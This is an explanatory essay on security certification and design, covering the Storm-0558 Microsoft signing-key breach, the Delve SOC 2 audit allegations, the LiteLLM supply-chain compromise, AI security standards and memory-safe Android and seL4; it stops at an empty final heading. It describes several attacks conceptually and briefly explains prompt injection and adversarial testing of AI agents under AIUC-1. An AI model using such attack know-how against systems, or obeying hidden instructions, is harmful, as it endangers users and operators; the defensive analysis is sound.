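The breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is a good argument for checklists. The government had identified the right control years before the breach and set a deadline for adopting it, and auditors had reported that OPM missed the deadline. The control was also a form of secure-by-design engineering.

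### One key for every mailbox

When somebody logs in to webmail, an identity system checks the password and any second factor. It then issues a token, a digital pass that names the user and is signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers. Even a hardware security key doesn't protect those users, because it only secures the login step, which the thief skips.

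The Cyber Safety Review Board traced the 2023 attack to a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. The attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used it to read business and government mail. Several things had gone wrong:

- **The key got out.** Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses and still could not establish how. It suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group got into its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer at a company it had just bought.
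- **The key still worked.** Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned anyone that an active key was getting old.
- **Business mail accepted a consumer key.** At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list. It didn't properly update the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds apart.
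- **Nobody checked whether Microsoft had issued the token.** The mail service looked for a valid signature, and the forged tokens had one.

The key and the software flaw together let Storm-0558 open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Its carefully chosen targets included 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

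The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that came only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so it couldn't look back at what the intruders had read. Even with the log, the State Department needed staff who would investigate an alert that had produced false alarms before, unlike the staff at Target, who had ignored the alerts they received.

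In September 2023 Microsoft publicly said that the stolen key had leaked through a "crash dump", a snapshot of a computer's memory after a failure. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public account until March 2024, after repeated questions. Until then, customers believed that Microsoft had found and closed the leak.

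### What the board found about design and culture

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". It compared Microsoft with three competitors, which had redesigned their login systems or built them differently:

- Google records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry, so the system can reject it even if the signature is perfect.
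- Amazon Web Services gives each user or role separate credentials and derives narrow signing keys from them. Each signature authorises one specific action, so a thief can't reuse it for something else.
- Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which limits what one stolen key can open.

Google's kind of check doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login, and it assumes that the attacker can't add entries to the database. The board's information came largely from meetings with the three companies, which compete with Microsoft, and the board did not report testing their systems. Still, the board says that each practice it recommended was already in use at one or more major providers, so Microsoft could hardly argue that the practices were impractical.

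The recommendations also include frequent automatic key replacement. If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, monthly replacement would have made it useless more than a year before the attack. A thief with continuing access could have stolen the next key too, so replacement limits the damage from a theft but does not prevent one.

The board blamed Microsoft's culture for leaving these weaknesses in place, citing decisions that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". In the clearest example, Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage and did not prioritize an automatic replacement system. Customers notice an outage immediately but aren't affected by an old key until someone steals it. The board recommended that Microsoft consider pausing new features until its security had substantially improved.

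### What the official approval covered

According to ProPublica, FedRAMP has approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud for "moderate" impact information, which is sensitive but not classified. The State Department held one of Microsoft's government licences, so its email probably ran in this environment or a similar one.

The approval process was poorly suited to catching the problem. The board found that federal compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". The stolen key also belonged to a consumer system that Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier, where a reviewer of a government product would have had little reason to look. The attacks on Heartland and Target similarly began outside the assessors' main scope.

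Some of the board's remedies would add to the checklist. The board wanted NIST to update its catalogue of controls, and FedRAMP to re-examine old approvals and hold special reviews in high-impact situations. It also wanted the government's cybersecurity agency to publish each year which recommended practices each major provider had adopted, and to name any provider that refused to answer. An auditor can check whether a company replaces keys monthly or stores them in isolated hardware.

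The confusion between consumer and business keys would have been harder to put on a checklist, because Microsoft didn't know about it. An engineer could have exposed it by signing a token with a consumer key and trying to open a business mailbox with that token, but it is hard to think of such a test before an attacker does.

A later case suggests that FedRAMP may approve a service even when its reviewers notice a gap. In March 2026, ProPublica reported on GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for some of the government's most sensitive information. As quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026), reviewers said Microsoft had failed for years to fully explain how it protects data moving between servers. FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies.

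### What Microsoft changed

By early July 2023, Microsoft had revoked the stolen key and fixed the software that accepted it for business mail. It also replaced other signing keys and began issuing new ones from its business systems, which it considered safer. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Two months later, it disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. That group also reached some of its source code.

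Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work full-time on the programme for 11 months. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Joyce, who served on the board, also described a significant effort to remove old technology and improve basic security.

Microsoft's latest update, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), reports that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made "significant progress". Its summary also describes hardware protection for cryptographic keys in Azure, its cloud platform, the kind of design change the board had asked for. But Microsoft set the objectives and assessed its own progress. Customers who want to know whether one stolen key could still open every mailbox would learn more from the age of the oldest signing key in use and the number of customers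 that a single key covers.

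## Certificates for AI suppliers: SOC 2, ISO 42001 and the Delve allegations

AI companies buy much of what they depend on, including training data, cloud services and the software that connects their products to models. They can't inspect every supplier, so they ask for paperwork, most often a SOC 2 report. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helped hundreds of companies obtain such reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Within days, attackers inserted credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use and whose maker had been a Delve client.

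### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 is a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accounting firm may sign the report. Unlike the payment card standard, it has no fixed list of controls. The AICPA publishes broad criteria for security and for four optional topics, such as privacy, and the company chooses controls that it says meet them. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

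*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) explains that the company and the auditor write different parts of the report. The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a promise that the description is accurate. The auditor designs a test for each control, records the result and writes the overall opinion. The division matters because an auditor who signs tests and results that somebody else wrote has not checked the controls.

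A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation, not a certificate, and a buyer has to read the report to learn what the supplier promised. A supplier with a short list of easy controls can get as clean an opinion from the auditor as one with a demanding list. Many buyers apparently don't read the report closely enough to notice. DeepDelver, whose company used its report to sell to large firms, found that quite a few ticked an internal box without opening it, while others were much stricter and wanted proof of individual claims. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights similarly describes buyers who take a SOC 2 report as a signal of trust and look no further, though its author runs a company in this market. Neither account is a survey, so they don't show what percentage of buyers do this.

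### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It follows the pattern of ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. The organisation sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and has its managers review the results. An outside body can then certify this arrangement, known in the standard as an AI management system.

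The "system" that the certificate covers is the organisation's set of procedures, not the AI model. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum resistance to jailbreaks. A company could hold the certificate and still release a model that a non-expert could jailbreak, provided that it had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and kept the records.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Amazon Web Services had obtained a certificate two months earlier for several services, including Bedrock, which offers other companies' models. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's cloud business have also been certified. A buyer needs to check which products and offices each certificate names, as with the IBM device whose certificate left out the banking software.

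These certificates still have some value, because a company that has never written down who may approve a release will probably handle an emergency worse than one that has. But ISO/IEC 42001 is little help in judging whether a particular model is safe.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025, at a reported valuation of $300 million. It sold software that was supposed to collect evidence of compliance automatically, and it introduced customers to audit firms. Delve told DeepDelver's company to expect about 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. It first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. After the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test.

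In December 2025 several hundred clients received an anonymous email. It warned them that a Delve spreadsheet, with links to their confidential audit reports, was open to the public, and that Delve was generating the reports itself. Staff at some of those companies pooled what they knew and published their findings the following March under the name DeepDelver. Delve disputed the main points in its *Response to Misleading Claims*:

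| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit conclusions | Delve wrote the tests, results and opinions before an auditor saw any evidence | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Evidence | Delve supplied invented board minutes, risk assessments and security exercises | These were templates for customers to review and change |
| Audit firms | Firms based in India signed without checking, through US front companies | The firms are accredited, and other compliance platforms use them too |
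| Automation | Most integrations were forms for uploading screenshots | Delve supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices |

Delve acknowledges that it gave customers draft reports and ready-made board minutes. According to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients in December that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. Delve and DeepDelver disagree about whether anyone did any real checking after the reports were drafted and before they were signed.

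DeepDelver's best evidence comes from the leaked drafts. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the collection, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. As Delve fairly points out, companies with the same controls will often use the same words, so this repetition alone proves little.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the control on staff changes because no significant changes to people or roles had happened during the period. All 259 also stated that no customer had left. If each company had only a 2% chance of changing a key role in three months, which is very low for a startup, the chance that none of the 259 did so would be 0.98^259, or about 0.5%. Every report also listed cyber insurance as a control but gave an unrelated result about security incidents. Some drafts contained the results and the auditor's favourable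 opinion before the client had filled in a description of its business.

So these sentences were almost certainly boilerplate. That doesn't settle whether there was fraud, because a placeholder in a draft does no harm if an auditor later tests the control and replaces the placeholder. DeepDelver alleges that several firms signed the template unchanged. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether this is true. Working papers record what an auditor examined and when, and would be hard to produce convincingly after the fact for hundreds of clients.

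The template defence does not cover one accusation. DeepDelver's company had forgotten to enrol some employees before the audit period began. Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete anyway, using identical evidence for each person. If true, this is fabrication, but the accusation rests on one anonymous client's account.

That client was also at fault. It adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, published a web page listing security measures it had never taken, and said nothing when software gave a buyer false answers. This makes the account more believable in one respect, since people seldom invent embarrassing details about themselves. It also suggests that some customers wanted the report far more than the security.

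### What happened to Delve afterwards

Delve's position shifted within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation involved in audits. It continued to deny the central charges and said the evidence suggested that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences and copied internal data to smear the company.

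That may be so, but stolen documents can be accurate. If a company's auditors had all been doing their job, it is not obvious why it would need to replace some of them and repeat the audits.

Delve's investors distanced themselves from the company. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from Y Combinator's directory. Particle.news' *Y Combinator Drops Delve After Allegations Over Open-Source Code and Compliance Claims* reported that Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave, and that Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million round, took down a post about its investment and later restored it.

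Reports conflict about Lovable's relationship with Delve. Inc. named Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients moving to rival platforms, but according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reposted, Lovable stated that it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left.

Press coverage through April 2026 mentions no finding by a court, a regulator or the accounting profession on whether the reports were fraudulent, though Delve faces a civil suit over a data breach at one of LiteLLM's users. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant and commentator Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, thought they were specific enough to take seriously, which seems right. Delve is known to have circulated drafts that already contained favourable results, but it has not been proven that auditors signed those results without testing anything.

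The uncertainty alone is a problem for Delve's clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable if the certificates turn out to be flawed. Some of Delve's clients handle American health records, and buying a report in good faith does not satisfy the privacy laws that cover those records.

### How malicious code got into LiteLLM

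LiteLLM gives a program one way to call AI models from many providers, so a developer can switch between them without rewriting much code. It can also run as a gateway for all of an organisation's AI traffic, which gives it access to the secret keys for several AI services. People download it about three million times a day.

The attack began with a different piece of software:

1. On 19 March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the later attacks back to this one.
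2. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of building its software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the exposure of an access token to the compromised scanner. PyPI is the public library from which programmers download Python packages.
3. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's own release process. A second version followed soon after.
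4. On each computer that installed it, the code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives the time as about three hours. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. Many were probably automated builds, so the number of affected organisations is smaller.

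The best-known victim is Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits people to produce and grade training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material, and counts at least seven class actions. *Mercor Data Breach* (2026), by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, cites reports that several terabytes of data were stolen. Meta paused its work with the company. Mercor was reportedly one of "thousands" of companies affected, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

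This attack took a longer route than the one on Target, which went through a single contractor. It began with a flaw in a free scanner and spread to a free library, then to a data supplier, and then to the business of at least one major AI developer. Meta could have thoroughly audited Mercor, the data supplier, without learning of Trivy, the scanner.

### Whether an honest audit would have caught it

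One of the suits against Mercor also names Delve and BerriAI, the maker of LiteLLM. According to a Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, Delve had certified BerriAI's compliance with "certain industry standards". These were probably SOC 2 and ISO 27001, Delve's main products. No public evidence shows that fake compliance caused the breach.

An honest SOC 2 auditor would probably have passed LiteLLM too. A Type II audit looks back over several months, but the attackers had compromised Trivy, LiteLLM's vulnerability scanner, only five days before they used it to get into LiteLLM. The auditor would also have tested the controls that LiteLLM had listed. Vulnerability scanning is a very common one, and the evidence for it would have been Trivy's records.

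A good auditor might still have found the underlying weakness by asking which programs in the build process could read the credentials for publishing a release. A vulnerability scanner doesn't need them. But SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to ask that exact question, and a price of $6,000 for several services together leaves little time for questions outside the list.

Pinning dependencies did protect some users. To "pin" a dependency, a developer names the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, pinned its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages, so its users were safe without having to notice anything. Pinning only works if the pinned version is itself clean, and a developer who never updates will also miss security fixes.

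After the attack, LiteLLM paused releases for a week. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes a forensic review by two outside firms and a release process rebuilt from scratch, with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, which limit what a thief can gain. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images so users could verify where an image came from.

Another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 21 October. This time LiteLLM's own release process "built, signed and published" it, according to the company's *What we are changing after October 21* (2026). The malware stole credentials and could load tools for controlling a computer remotely, and it reached both PyPI and the Docker images. The company said the attacker had to get past several independent controls, and that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

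The signature worked as designed in October, correctly showing that the software had come from LiteLLM's release process. Users who took it as a sign that the software was safe were assuming that no attacker controlled that process. Users who had pinned an earlier version were again protected.

### Newer AI security standards: documents, processes and properties

Standards bodies have started to write security requirements specifically for AI. It helps to sort these requirements by what an auditor would have to do to check them.

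*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, published in 2025 by the European standards organisation ETSI, obliges developers to "document and maintain a clear audit trail" of their system's design and their plans for maintaining it. An auditor checks this by reading the documents. Such records wouldn't have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, but good ones make it much faster to work out afterwards what an attacker accessed or changed.

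The same standard requires developers to release only models and systems that have been "tested as part of a security assessment process". The auditor checks that the tests took place, and perhaps that the testers were competent. A model that failed half the tests could still meet this requirement as written, depending on how the company's process handles failures.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of "overlays" for AI. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue, which US agencies use, and adapts them to one situation, such as a company running AI agents or one developing models. The catalogue already includes least privilege, which it defines as "allowing only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that their tasks require. This property applies to every user and program, including the scanner in the LiteLLM case. An engineer could have tested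 it there within minutes by running the scanner and trying to read the publishing credentials from inside it.

Most of ETSI's baseline consists of documents and processes. NIST's catalogue contains all three kinds, but an organisation that treats it as a list of policies to write can reduce even least privilege to a document. The auditor then reads in the policy that access is limited and marks the control as met without testing it.

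Property clauses are rarer for AI models than for the computers around them because they are harder to enforce. Engineers can specify exactly which files a scanner may read, and the operating system will enforce that limit. They can specify just as clearly that a model must never follow instructions hidden in a web page, but nobody can enforce that rule in the same way, so standards tend to require testing instead.

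AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, takes this approach and pairs it with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, created the standard and offers the insurance. Companies must have outsiders regularly attack their agents, using methods such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This clause requires a process, testing, to check for a property, resistance to attack. Passing shows that the agent withstood those particular testers at the time of the tests.

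The insurance could improve the incentives. A payment card assessor who passes an insecure shop keeps the fee and usually loses nothing, while an insurer that covers an unreliable agent may have to pay for the damage. This effect is weaker if the policy caps payouts at a low figure or excludes the failures buyers fear most, because the insurer then has little to lose from a lenient test and still earns money from every company that passes.

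## Building security in: certified secure systems and memory-safe Android

An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, so a buyer learns little from it about how the company builds its products. Since the 1980s governments have also tried to certify the design of computer systems, using a scheme whose top grade required mathematical proof. Few products reached that grade, and vendors later sold "certified" payment terminals that a criminal could tap with a paperclip. Google took a different route with Android, its phone operating system. Around 2019 it began moving new code to programming languages that rule out one common and dangerous kind of flaw, and the number of such flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

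### The Orange Book's top grade

The idea of certifying a design goes back to the 1970 Ware Report, which a task force chaired by Willis Ware wrote for the US Department of Defense. The report recommended separate certificates for designs and installations. The task force wanted technical experts to test each system on behalf of the agency that ran it, and to test it again as circumstances changed. It also warned against adding uncertified parts to a certified system, because tests might not show whether the boundary between them held.

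In 1983 the department turned these ideas into a grading scheme, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Grades ran from D, for systems that met none of the higher standards, up to A1. C2, a fairly low grade, mostly required familiar features such as individual logins and a log of who did what. At the B grades, the system itself had to enforce classification labels, so a user with access to secret files could not pass one to somebody without clearance, even on purpose.

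A1 required essentially the same safeguards as the grade below it, B3, but much stronger evidence that they worked:

1. The developers wrote a mathematical model of the security policy and proved that it was consistent.
2. They wrote a formal specification of the system and showed, with proofs where possible, that it obeyed the model.
3. They argued, without a full proof, that the actual code matched the specification.
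4. They searched systematically for covert channels, which are ways to leak information through something not meant for communication. One program might fill and empty a disk, for example, while another watches the free space.
5. They protected delivery, so that the customer received the same system that the evaluators had examined.

An A1 system therefore came with something close to a design guarantee, but step 3 left a gap between the proof and the running code.

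Only a handful of products earned the A1 grade. Developers had to build the system around a small, simple core from the start, which ruled out most existing products. Proofs and evaluation took years, while ordinary computers got faster and gained features that customers wanted. Demand was also low, since most buyers would accept a much lower grade. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s on a system intended for A1 and cancelled it in 1990 without bringing it to market.

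C2 was far more popular, but it isn't clear that it did much good. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), one panelist recalled systems being "blessed at C2" and said "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." That is one person's opinion, but workshop participants also cited the Orange Book as an example of certification with mixed results at best.

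### Certified card terminals and a paperclip

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and a few other standards in the 1990s. It can apply to almost any product. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of systems that identify rubbish bins where households pay by how full their bins are. The vendor claims certain security properties, sometimes following a standard list for that type of product, and a laboratory checks those claims. Levels from 1 to 7 describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked, so a product with a higher level is not necessarily harder to attack.

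Card terminals have such a standard list. A terminal must either detect, "with a high probability", a device that records customers' PINs, or respond in a way that keeps the PIN safe. In 2008 Murdoch and Anderson, working with Saar Drimer, showed that several terminals on the market did neither. The Ingenico i3300 had a compartment at the back where a criminal could hide the recording device. The criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

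Vendors advertised the i3300 as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and its report, both of which should have been public, and got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result and issued a certificate. The British banks' association ran this cut-down process itself and called the terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction that some vendors dropped. The i3300 is therefore poor evidence against Common Criteria evaluations done properly, but better evidence that people will imitate a respected label if nobody defends it. GCHQ, the agency responsible for the scheme in Britain, apparently showed little interest in defending it.

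IBM's 4758, the key-storage device whose certificate left out its banking software, had a much more rigorous evaluation. A thief who opened the case would have faced tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But an attacker could get the keys out through the software without touching the case:

1. The software used strong 112-bit keys but also supported old 56-bit keys, which a computer can find by trying every possibility. A sensible rule forbade exporting a strong key encrypted under a weak one.
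2. The attacker had the device create two weak keys, then found both by trial. This took two days in 2001.
3. A strong key is just two 56-bit halves, and the software did not check that the halves belonged together. The attacker joined the two known keys into one apparently strong key.
4. The device exported the bank's strong keys encrypted under the attacker's key, and the attacker decrypted them.

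Finding a genuine 112-bit key could take up to 2^112 attempts, while finding two 56-bit keys takes at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 attempts. The attack never broke the export rule, so an auditor who confirmed the rule was in force would have learned nothing about the flaw.

Murdoch and colleagues think certification decayed partly because different people came to rely on it. Ware had in mind a single agency that owned the secrets, ran the evaluation and suffered if the evaluation was wrong. In card payments, the vendor picks the laboratory, the bank buys the terminal, and a customer may end up paying for fraud. Banks have cited certificates in disputes with customers while withholding the reports behind them, so the customer's expert has nothing to examine. Certificates also become outdated, and they usually expire only after the vendor has discontinued the product. The researchers suggest that a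 new criminal technique should trigger a fresh evaluation.

### How a memory-safety bug works

Google's change to Android concerns bugs in how programs use memory. In C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in, the programmer has to keep track of which parts of memory are in use. Here is a typical mistake, written in the newer language Rust and similar to an example in Kayssel's *Rust Security Code Review*.

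```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];  // a list of three numbers
let first = &scores[0];             // note where the first one is stored
scores.push(40);                    // add a fourth number
println!("{}", first);              // look up the first one again
```

If the list has no room for a fourth number, the third line copies the whole list to a larger area of memory and frees the old one, but `first` still points to the old area. By the time the last line runs, another part of the program may have stored other data there, perhaps sent by an attacker. The program then treats that data as its own. Similar mistakes can let an attacker overwrite memory and take control of the device.

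A C++ compiler will accept the equivalent code, and the program will often pass its tests because the old number tends to stay in memory for a while.

Rust's compiler rejects it because nothing may change data while another part of the program still holds a reference to that data. The third line breaks this rule because the last line still uses `first`, and the programmer has to fix the error before the program can run. For mistakes the compiler can't detect in advance, such as asking for the tenth item in a list of three, Rust checks while the program runs and stops it if the check fails. As with hardware login keys, the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger.

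Before this, Google had relied on patching flaws after they were found, making flaws harder to exploit, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to see if it crashes. Google (2024) says these methods helped, but the work was never finished. New code brought new flaws, and even heavily fuzzed code still contained some.

### Why Google changed only new code

Rewriting Android's many millions of lines of C and C++ would take years, so Google left most of the old code alone and concentrated on the languages used for new code. This works because most flaws are in recently written or changed code. People have had time to find and fix the flaws in older code.

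Google's simulation assumes that a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. If flaws disappear at a constant rate, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t/2.5). After five years that is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

Some invented numbers show what this means for a whole system. Suppose programmers introduce 400 memory flaws a year. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, the total settles at 400 × 2.5 = 1,000, and it stays there however hard everybody works at the usual rate of repair. If all new code were memory-safe from today, about 135 flaws would remain after five years and 18 after ten, without anybody rewriting old code. (Google's own switch was gradual, and its simulation allows ten years for it.)

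Researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody found, so old code may look cleaner than it is because fewer people are examining it. This matters more now that AI systems can search old code cheaply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, reports that the company's model Claude found bugs in open-source libraries that people had missed for years. Android's old code could contain more flaws than the curve predicts, although fixing them would still make it safer.

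### Android's results

Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the yearly share stayed above 70% through 2021 and has been below that since. It was 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025, the latest year with figures.

A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the counts are more informative. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Based on 27 flaws by September, Google projected 36 for 2024, a fall of 84% in five years. Google was also hardening its old code at the time, so the new languages probably aren't the only cause. But the timing fits the simulation well, and it is hard to see what else would explain such a large and steady drop.

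The same figures suggest that other kinds of flaws increased from about 70 in 2019, when the 223 memory-safety flaws were 76% of the total, to about 114 in 2024, when the 36 memory-safety flaws were 24%. Rust does not prevent flaws such as a missing permission check. Android still needs constant patching, and The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update fixed 216 flaws. Of these, 23 were critical, and one allowed an attacker to run code on a phone without the owner doing anything.

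Google also compares how many memory-safety flaws each language produces per line. In 2022 it had found none in Android's Rust code, though it didn't expect this to last (Google, 2022). By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one flaw, in a library for reading images. Google caught it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, which puts empty guard areas around large blocks of memory, would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. That is about 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

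One flaw is a tiny sample. A standard 95% confidence interval around a count of one goes up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times better than C and C++. The bigger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, because researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, which makes Rust look better.

Differences in reporting have the opposite effect. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing counts of published vulnerabilities because the two communities treat potential flaws differently. Rust programmers consider a library faulty if any ordinary use of it could corrupt memory, even if no real program uses it that way. In C, the same problem would usually be considered the caller's mistake. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio, but neither problem comes close to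 explaining a factor of hundreds.

### What Rust's guarantee assumes

Rust's promise covers one class of flaw, and it depends on several things outside the programmer's own code.

**Unsafe blocks.** Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that Rust's compiler can't check for memory safety. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for checking them. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Reviewers can focus on them when looking for memory flaws, whereas in C++ a flaw could be anywhere.

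Almost every Rust program uses the standard library, which contains a lot of unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several flaws that a Microsoft team found there with an AI scanner. Some of them let entirely safe code corrupt memory. Volunteers and companies are now checking the library mathematically. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports 11,970 successful automated checks in a library of roughly 34,000 functions, though each check covers only certain kinds of memory error.

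A bug in the Rust compiler can make it accept code that it should reject. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes one reported in October 2026. In December, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude had found another, which let a five-line program read memory it had already released.

Rust's rules depend on memory keeping what the program stored in it, but on some memory chips an attacker can change stored data by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells.

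How much the compiler bugs matter depends on the threat model. The Rust project says that exploiting the October bug takes malicious code, so a programmer is unlikely to trigger it by accident. Google mainly needs protection from its own engineers' mistakes, and Rust still provides that very well. A company that runs strangers' Rust code and relies on the compiler to contain it has a serious problem. Memory safety also does not protect against code that is malicious from the start. The stolen-credential attack on LiteLLM used Python, which is also memory-safe.

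### seL4: a proof about the code itself

The strongest example of a design guarantee in an operating system is probably seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification says, which the Orange Book did not require even at A1.

Further security proofs show that programs running on the kernel can't change one another's data or learn one another's information without permission. If an attacker takes over an unimportant program, the kernel keeps the attack from spreading to a critical one. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, completed the set of security proofs for AArch64, the processor design in most phones. Some design-based protections for AI agents rely on the same kind of separation between programs.

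These proofs have assumptions too:

- The processor works as its documentation describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A small amount of low-level code that the proofs leave out, including the code that starts the system, is correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either trustworthy or restricted by other hardware.
- Nobody is extracting secrets from timing. A program may be able to infer something about its neighbour from how long its own operations take, and the confidentiality proof doesn't rule this out.
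- Whoever set up the system gave each program the right permissions. The kernel will faithfully enforce a bad configuration.

The proof also took a lot of work. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C. That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of code, which largely explains why so little software has been verified this way.

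AI is changing this quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A month later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that proved key security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them because a small program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

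People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the desired properties and how the processor behaves. An error in those lines could lead to a valid proof of the wrong thing. So as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove.

### Who pays for safer design

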